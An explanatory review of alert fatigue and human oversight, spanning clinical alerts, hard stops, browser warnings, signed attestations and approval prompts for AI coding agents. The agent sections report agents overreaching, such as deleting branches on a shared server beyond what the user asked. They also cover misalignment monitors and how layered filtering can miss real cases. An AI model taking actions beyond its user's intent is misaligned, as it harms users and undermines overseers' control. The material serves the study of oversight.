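*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) found a similar gap at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran without showing its scores to staff. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by individual prediction. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, and doing so might have improved it.

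Silencing alerts about a patient for a few hours after the first would cut repeats, as Ancker and colleagues recommend, but it can also make the alerts less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come when sepsis was close. Repeated alerts may not be redundant when a patient is getting worse, though repeated vaccine reminders probably are.

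A hospital can also raise the alert threshold and accept that it will miss more cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier, rule-based alert had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team chose a threshold meant to avoid this for the new alert, which caught 76% of cases, just short of their 80% target.

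Clinicians do respond to alerts from some sepsis systems. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals use a learned model called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Over two years, clinicians there evaluated 89% of the patients it flagged, recording whether they thought each had sepsis, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes the researchers saying that users of most systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts. The precision of TREWS, its design and staff training may each help explain the difference.

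When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients were 18.7% less likely to die than when nobody assessed the alert in that time. This doesn't prove that responding saved lives, because clinicians may have been quicker to recognise sepsis in patients with typical symptoms, who may also have been easier to treat.

Randomised trials are more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning on the patient's record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. It also increased the time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 days to 24.1. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from involving a pharmacist. In a second trial, at a Thai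 hospital, an alert from a machine-learning model raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%.

Outcomes can improve without clear evidence that people acted on the alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that after several Korean hospitals introduced an AI warning system, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. But among patients with alerts, the time until doctors stepped up antibiotics or critical care did not fall significantly. The alerts may have helped in ways these times don't capture, or other parts of care may have changed.

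### Alerts that state their own likelihood

A graded alarm shows how likely it is to be right. BoneView's solid and dashed boxes work this way. Suppose the monitor with 135 alerts labels 45 of them "likely", of which 32 are real, and 90 "possible", of which 8 are real. Precision is 30% overall, but 71% for the "likely" alerts and 9% for the "possible" ones, so a reviewer has less reason to ignore a "likely" alert than an unlabeled one.

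Many prescribing systems already grade their alerts, but usually by severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the warning were right. In the rule for when an alert is worth checking, severity changes the loss avoided, but it doesn't indicate precision, which is how often the alert is right. A warning of a deadly interaction may still be false for nearly every patient who triggers it.

Doctors respond to severity levels to some extent. In one hospital in van der Sijs's review, they overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones. The gap was much smaller for interaction alerts, where they overrode 85% of high-level alerts and 93% of low-level ones. In a study of primary care, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 85% of low-level ones, so they overrode low-level alerts least often. The studies are hard to compare because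 the systems defined their levels differently.

A hospital could use the score a learned model already produces to grade its alerts by likelihood, but it would first have to find out how likely the condition is at each score. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't the probability of sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 in Atlanta. A hospital that wanted to label some alerts "sepsis likely" would have to work out the cut-off from its own patients' data.

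## Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents, unlike prescribing software, interrupt their users to ask permission for routine steps as well as risky ones. Coding agents are a common example. A developer describes a software task, and the agent uses a language model to carry it out by reading files, editing code and running commands on the developer's computer.

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the developer for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt shows the proposed action, which the developer approves or rejects. The prompt matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

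Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a project). The agent found branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, a developer has to read the command, work out what it will delete and compare that with what they asked for.

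### A dangerous command among routine prompts

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested how often people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

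The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also tested the classifier behind its "auto mode", which decides in the user's place whether an action can go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had checked only the commands that the classifier allowed, and had been no more attentive than before, they and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

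Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with habit or tiredness, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may include more people who click quickly.

### How far the result applies to real work

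The testers had less at stake than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. They also had no project of their own to compare the command with. A developer who asked for a small change to a web page may be surprised by a command that deletes a database, even if they are barely reading. On the other hand, people may try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands in the test were clearly dangerous. Developers at work might therefore catch even fewer subtle mistakes.

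Anthropic, which offers the automatic alternative, published these results when it made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users. It reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier blocked but not how many safe ones, so by this measure a tester who blocked every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode partly fills this gap. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff. A wrong block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% in the experiment.

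The nearest comparison for people is ordinary use of Claude Code, where they reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected routine prompts at about that rate, they were more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous one, so their decisions depended at least partly on what they were asked to approve.

The experiment measures attention to requests for approval. Its prompts carried no risk score or warning, so it isn't evidence about whether reviewers use confidence signals. Someone who has clicked through 50 plain prompts might still stop at one marked "high risk". Researchers could test this by adding that mark to half of the dangerous prompts and to a few safe ones, since a real risk flag would sometimes be wrong.

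### How people get rid of prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. Approval rates can't show whether people have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Users can also turn off approval prompts for a whole category of commands by writing an allow-rule. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A rule allowing Python removes almost as much protection as one allowing any shell command, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

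The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Actions that go ahead without a prompt don't count towards the 97%, so people look at a much smaller share of what their agents do than that figure might suggest.

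Developers who set a broad approval rule may be acting reasonably. If hardly any prompts matter, answering hundreds of them may take more effort than it's worth, as with hospital alerts that are often false alarms. But the rule also removes the prompt for the rare dangerous command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Reading such a prompt carefully doesn't help much, because it doesn't show the command's effects.

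Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would make auto mode look safer.

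### What developers say they do

Independent surveys also suggest that developers approve many actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for any single type was lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

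Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review.

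Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions. Another possible explanation is that developers who approve actions without looking are more likely to have had an incident themselves.

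Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. About 77% said they take more care over requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they take more care when a request is unexpected.

If these answers are accurate, developers already sort prompts by risk, which a risk flag would do for them. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so people may be worse at this sorting than they think. A third of the practitioners also said they had become less careful over time.

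An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, also found that people approve actions they should probably refuse. The experiment had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. It compared approving each action, having an AI model review each one, and writing rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either other method. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made its request, and people approved most of the actions that went too far.

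### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, so users have less chance to get into the habit of approving them. Plans are also usually easier to read than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone.

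Developers seem to pay particular attention to whether an agent is doing what they meant. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though agents may attempt such commands less often.

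But a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design or want to add a detail. A single command leaves less room for such preferences. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they are good at judging whether plans are safe. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether people would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because it hid dangerous commands only in permission prompts.

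Approving a plan can't fully replace checking the steps either. "Remove old branches" sounds reasonable in a plan, but whether it does harm depends on which branches the command deletes. A plan might help more if it listed the steps that can't be undone. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A clear list of irreversible steps would let the user refuse them in advance and give the classifier better evidence of what the user had agreed to.

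A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and became more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Labels, warnings and careful checks

Studies in which developers see a risk label on an agent's action seem to be rare. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of a simpler label, which marked code as written by a language model. Developers looked at the labelled code for longer and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Such a label appears on everything the model writes, so it can't direct developers to the mistakes.

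*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested more specific warnings, but on chatbot users rather than developers. For two weeks, 45 people used a browser extension that flagged worrying behaviour in their conversations with AI. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but the effects on their trust and behaviour were mixed. An organisation that only asked its staff whether such warnings were useful would probably get too favourable an answer.

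Reviewers who check an agent's work may still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly wrong. When they missed the subtle faults, they were often still highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A risk flag could show such reviewers where to look, but they would still need to know what to test.

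### Alerts about an AI company's own agents

AI companies also use agents for their own work, and some run software that monitors these agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model acting as a reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

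OpenAI's staff receive very few alerts compared with doctors. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 runs triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI sent these to its safety and security teams for review. That is about seven a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 runs. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

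With so few alerts, staff should have time to examine each one properly. Many of the 1,000 came from employees deliberately testing the system rather than from ordinary work. The figures don't show how many of the rest were real problems or what staff did about them. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees can only report what they notice.

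Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. Claude Code's classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first flags. Anthropic found that the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. If each of OpenAI's layers passes on only some of the cases it receives, it may lose real problems in the same way, and the staff at the end would never see them.

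OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build, and can stop a conversation when it finds a concern. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers to halt further actions, keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with the intended work. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. A reviewer who gets an alert may therefore have to repair harm that a permission prompt would have given them a chance to prevent.

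## Forcing reviewers to acknowledge a warning

A permission prompt makes the reviewer click before an action goes ahead, but the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Designers can go further by asking the reviewer for a reason, making the reviewer wait, or blocking the action altogether.

| Step | What the reviewer must do | What the software can verify |
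|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | That it displayed the notice |
| Closable pop-up | Close it | That someone closed it, and how fast |
| Required click | Choose an answer, such as "proceed" or "cancel" | Which answer they chose |
| Required reason | Pick a reason from a menu or type one | That the field isn't empty |
| Enforced delay | Wait | That the time has passed |
| Hard stop | Change the action or get someone else's permission | That the action didn't go ahead, or who allowed it |

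Only the hard stop can block the reviewer's action. The other steps leave the same record whether the reviewer thought carefully about the warning or just wanted it to go away.

A single system may use several of these steps. At the Boston-area clinics in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers warned of a life-threatening drug interaction had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If the interaction was likely to cause serious injury, they could override the alert after choosing a reason from a menu. Less serious interactions produced only a passive notice.

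Studies use different names for these steps. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* calls an alert a hard stop if the prescriber must respond before moving on. Under the stricter definition, an alert that the prescriber can answer alone is only a forced acknowledgment. The difference matters because an alert that takes a click to pass may have very different effects from one that takes a pharmacist's permission.

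### Two trials in Philadelphia

In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began two randomised trials that allow a rough comparison of forced acknowledgment with blocking. Both concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with some other drugs.

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested alerts about prescribing warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. They assigned 1,963 clinicians to either the software's ordinary passive alert or a customised alert that required a response. According to the trial's entry in a database run by Veeva, the customised alert asked for a "reason for override".

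Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the trial's margin of error, the true rate for alerts that required a response could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%, so requiring a response may help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The other trial used a much stronger alert, for warfarin combined with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom told Penn Medicine that this is one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. When a clinician ordered both drugs, a pop-up blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past it by stating in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist called clinicians about the combination,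 which was the hospitals' usual safeguard.

Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, compared with 14% of the 148 in the control group. The researchers counted an order as dropped if the clinician did not place it again within 10 minutes. If pharmacists often called later than that, this measure would miss the orders they changed, and the real gap would be smaller.

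The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so sure to work that it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group. After six months the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, but Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

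If clinicians in the blocked group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. So the block stopped roughly 85 extra orders, and the researchers found one delayed treatment for about every 21 of them. Whether that was worth it depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented. The trial's main measure can't show this, because it counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed the drug.

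Requiring clinicians to respond to the warning made no measurable difference, while refusing the order quadrupled the share of orders they dropped. The trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the forcefulness of the warning may not explain the whole difference between their results.

### Hard stops in other hospitals

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in the strict sense, where the user can't proceed at all or needs a third party's permission. At least 79% of the studies that measured processes, such as whether staff ordered the right test, found an improvement, as did at least 79% of those that measured outcomes. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that only half of the studies focusing on patients' health found a benefit, so the outcomes seem to include how hospitals delivered care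 as well.

Four of the studies compared hard stops with softer alerts, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, staff had to renew orders for physically restraining patients. Both kinds of alert increased renewals, but the hard stop did no better. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm, so the review is better evidence that hard stops change behaviour than that they make patients safer.

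Hard stops also led some staff to look for ways around them. One hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Doctors did not record the purpose more often, and some said they avoided the template because of the hard stop. In another study, researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the value that triggered an alert. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this made the record inaccurate or contradictory.

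These workarounds can leave an organisation worse off than before, because other staff may rely on the false data. Studies that found staff accepted hard stops well usually attributed this to involving staff in the design and responding quickly to their complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) likewise recommends including doctors and pharmacists in the decisions. One of the studies that reported good acceptance attributed it partly to the hard stops being rare.

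### The wider evidence on alerts

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the clinician and required a response. The alerts improved prescribing in 84% of the studies, but less often in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced or tracked it over time (50 of 56). Only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing, so some of the improvements may have had other causes. Journals may also be more willing to publish successes.

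Interruptive alerts worked in 8 of the 12 randomised trials that tested them. Bell and colleagues found no randomised trials of passive alerts, though all four weaker studies of passive alerts reported improvements. So the review can't show how much the interruption adds. It also puts a pop-up that takes one click in the same category as the Philadelphia block. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* compares the two kinds of alert more directly, though without randomisation. Clinicians responded far more to interruptive reminders about helping patients stop smoking than to passive ones. Postponing a reminder saved them no time, partly because the reminder came back.

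*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government health agency AHRQ, concludes with moderate certainty that decision support systems reduce medication errors, and with low certainty that they reduce harm from drugs. But most studies reported either benefits or harms, not both, so AHRQ could not easily estimate the net effect. The Philadelphia block, for example, would have looked like a complete success if no one had been watching for delayed treatment.

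### What people enter when they must give a reason

Requiring reviewers to give a reason is supposed to make them think and to leave a record that others can check. Two studies examined the reasons clinicians entered, and neither found them reliable.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where prescribers had to choose an option from a menu each time they overrode an alert. In 43% of the 4.2 million overrides they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, and in another 38% they chose the option for giving no reason. They typed an explanation for fewer than 1% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

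Pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. So an empty or meaningless reason is poor evidence of a bad decision, and an auditor who read only the menu choices would have had little chance of finding the other 21%.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had a better menu, because a researcher could check its options against the record. The most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Prescribers chose it for 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, but ordered the monitoring in only 43 of those cases (36%). They kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust the dose (60%). These were the clinicians with the highest override rates, so others may keep their promises more often.

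Prescribers who chose "other" were supposed to explain why, but the software let them skip the explanation, and they did so in 80 of 98 cases. The researchers still found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. Choosing "other" was therefore usually defensible in this sample, unlike choosing the most reassuring answer, which was usually untrue.

It is unclear whether anyone at either institution routinely read the reasons. A menu could be more useful if the doctor's choice triggered a follow-up. If a doctor promises a blood test within two weeks, for example, the software could check at the deadline whether the doctor has ordered it and send a reminder if not.

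### Web browser warnings

Experiments on warnings have been much larger in web browsers than in hospitals. When a browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the genuine website, it shows a full-page warning, and the user can turn back or click through. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to seven versions of this warning and recorded what users did on 130,754 occasions (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*).

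People clicked through Chrome's standard warning 68% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56% of the time. The Firefox version required two clicks instead of one, but the extra click probably explains little of the difference, because 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second.

Removing the picture of a person from the Firefox version made no difference, and neither did restyling it to look like a Google product. Adding a policeman or a traffic light to Chrome's warning didn't help, and a picture of a criminal reduced click-through by only about one percentage point. Felt and colleagues conclude that the wording, the layout or the default button must have made the difference. The Firefox warning avoided jargon, gave instructions and made one option the clear default.

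An extra step may work better if it adds new information. In Firefox itself, people who made both clicks then saw a third step, a pop-up with more technical detail, and 15% of them turned back there. They may have read the new information or found the extra step too much trouble.

Badly configured but harmless websites trigger many of these warnings, so turning back is not always the right decision. Felt and colleagues wanted fewer people to click through because they considered caution safer. But the experiment did not record which sites were dangerous, so we can't tell from the results whether people became better at telling attacks from false alarms.

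People take some browser warnings much more seriously than others. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through only about a fifth of warnings that a site might infect their computer. Their browsing history and the site's reputation influenced whether they did. People may also click through connection warnings more often partly because they have learned that these are often false alarms.

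A warning can have a large effect even when it doesn't force anyone to respond. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a long experiment in which a company's employees received simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on the links 3,964 times. Those who saw a short warning at the top of suspicious emails clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed one clicked 1,289 times. The warning appeared next to the link when employees were deciding whether to click, and following it took almost no effort, whereas a doctor who heeds a drug alert may have to find another treatment.

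### Pauses and extra clicks with AI advice

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend extra clicks and disclaimers at critical points to reduce over-reliance on AI. The browser results suggest that a click alone would do little, but a delay might do more because reviewers can't shorten it by clicking without reading.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested delays with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

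These ratings predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one version, the software made people wait ten seconds when their trust was high, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, slowing people down did not reduce under-reliance, and explanations supporting the AI's answer worked better. Time to think may help people notice a problem with advice they were about to accept, but it gives them no new reason to accept advice they doubt.

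The experiment is encouraging because it improved the decisions themselves, not just the record of them. But each condition had only 20 to 30 people, and the pauses depended on participants reporting their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough. A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases a day might also spend the ten-second pause looking at something else.

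The effect of an extra step also depends on which choice it makes harder. In *SimClinician* (2025), a computer simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's diagnoses. It also reduced one kind of override by two to three percentage points under two of the three decision policies tested. No real psychologists took part, so the result only reflects the simulation's assumptions, but real reviewers could plausibly respond in a similar way. If rejecting an AI's output takes a click and a written reason while accepting it takes neither, a busy reviewer has an incentive to accept, and a step meant to ensure careful review could increase over-reliance.

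### Blocking right and wrong actions alike

Forcing reviewers to acknowledge a warning changes their behaviour most when the software blocks the action, but a block also stops correct actions. A reviewer can dismiss a mistaken pop-up in a second, whereas a mistaken block can delay a patient's treatment for days.

Suppose a hospital turns an alert into a hard stop with no way round it. If p is the alert precision, blocking pays when

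p × benefit of stopping a wrong action > (1 − p) × harm of stopping a right one

In the earlier example, 40 of the monitor's 135 alerts are real. Blocking every flagged output would stop 40 errors and 95 correct outputs, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping an error is at least about 2.4 times the harm of stopping a correct output. For the 45 alerts labelled "likely", of which 32 are real, the benefit only has to be about 0.4 times the harm. For the 90 labelled "possible", of which 8 are real, it has to be more than 10 times the harm. The hospital might therefore block the "likely" cases and show a passive notice for the rest.

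Hard stops suit problems that the software can identify with near certainty, such as a doctor ordering a laboratory test that the patient has already had. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors phoned after 3% of the alerts, and the hospital saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Some may have given up on a repeat test they wanted because calling was a nuisance, but they usually had an earlier result to work with.

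In the warfarin trial, the software could detect that a clinician had ordered both drugs but not whether the patient needed both. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV. The trial's designers anticipated one such reason, preventing pneumonia, and let clinicians enter it to get past the block. But this exemption relied on the clinician's word and didn't cover every patient who needed both drugs.

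More precise warnings can reduce the need to force reviewers to acknowledge them. Bell and colleagues include a large randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, where researchers tailored drug interaction alerts to intensive care. Doctors gave fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Of the 10 studies in which Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of interaction alerts, only 5 found any improvement in prescribing.

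## Signed statements and written reasons

Many of the reasons clinicians picked from menus were empty or untrue, and it is unclear whether anyone read them. An attestation goes further by having the reviewer sign or click a statement, such as "I have examined this case and agree with the result", which the organisation keeps on file under the reviewer's name.

Signing might improve decisions by reminding reviewers of their duty to check, but the reminder has to come before they decide. It might also make them more careful because they could later have to explain a mistake, though this depends on someone being likely to look at the record and ask questions.

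### Signing as a reminder

The best-known evidence for reminders turned out to be false. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people are more honest when they sign a statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Reportedly, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments built the idea into their policies.

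*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people. The research team included all five of the original authors. One study repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, and signing first did not reduce the share who cheated, the amount they overstated or the expenses they claimed. The other five used dice or word puzzles and also found no benefit from signing first.

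After Kristal and colleagues posted the original insurance data, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showed that someone had fabricated the data. For the first car on each policy, about as many customers had supposedly driven 49,500 to 50,000 miles (126) as under 500 (115), and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Half of the records were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023) in *Living #100*. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), who write the blog, later reported in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had also moved records between groups in the puzzle experiment.

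For a reviewer's attestation, whether signing helps at all matters more than where the signature goes. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments in which people who signed at the bottom were about as dishonest as people who signed nothing. One of these was in the retracted paper, so only their own dice experiment remains, and they consider the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion.

Promising to be honest can make people somewhat more honest. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people play an online game in which they could evade tax. Of the 21 oaths they tested, 10 significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so an organisation that writes its own statement can't assume it will work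 well. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth overall, although in one of its studies the oath made people more dishonest.

These experiments are about lying for money, whereas a reviewer who misses an error usually isn't lying. An attestation might stop someone from claiming to have read a file they never opened, but it won't help them notice its errors. Suppose 100 of an AI system's outputs each contain an error, and reviewers open the file for 60 of them and notice the error in half of those, so they catch 30. If an attestation makes them open eight more files, about the size of the best oath's effect, they catch four more errors.

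Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check more. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated system, people told about the system's errors checked its results more thoroughly, but people told about their own responsibility did not.

### Having to answer for mistakes

Researchers have tested answerability in simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a task in which 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that signalled when to act. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 out of six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. When the aid failed to mention an event, they missed 2.4 out of six events, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid.

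Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a task of this kind and led some students to expect that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions less often followed wrong instructions from the aid and less often missed events it didn't mention. What people have to answer for probably matters too, since a reviewer whose manager asks only how many cases they finished has no extra reason to check those cases.

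Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that a researcher was usually present as an authority figure in such experiments. Reviewers who click a statement are often alone. Wilkins had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how accountable they felt. With so few people and eleven measures, this is weak evidence that expecting to answer for their decisions affects what people do when no authority figure is present.

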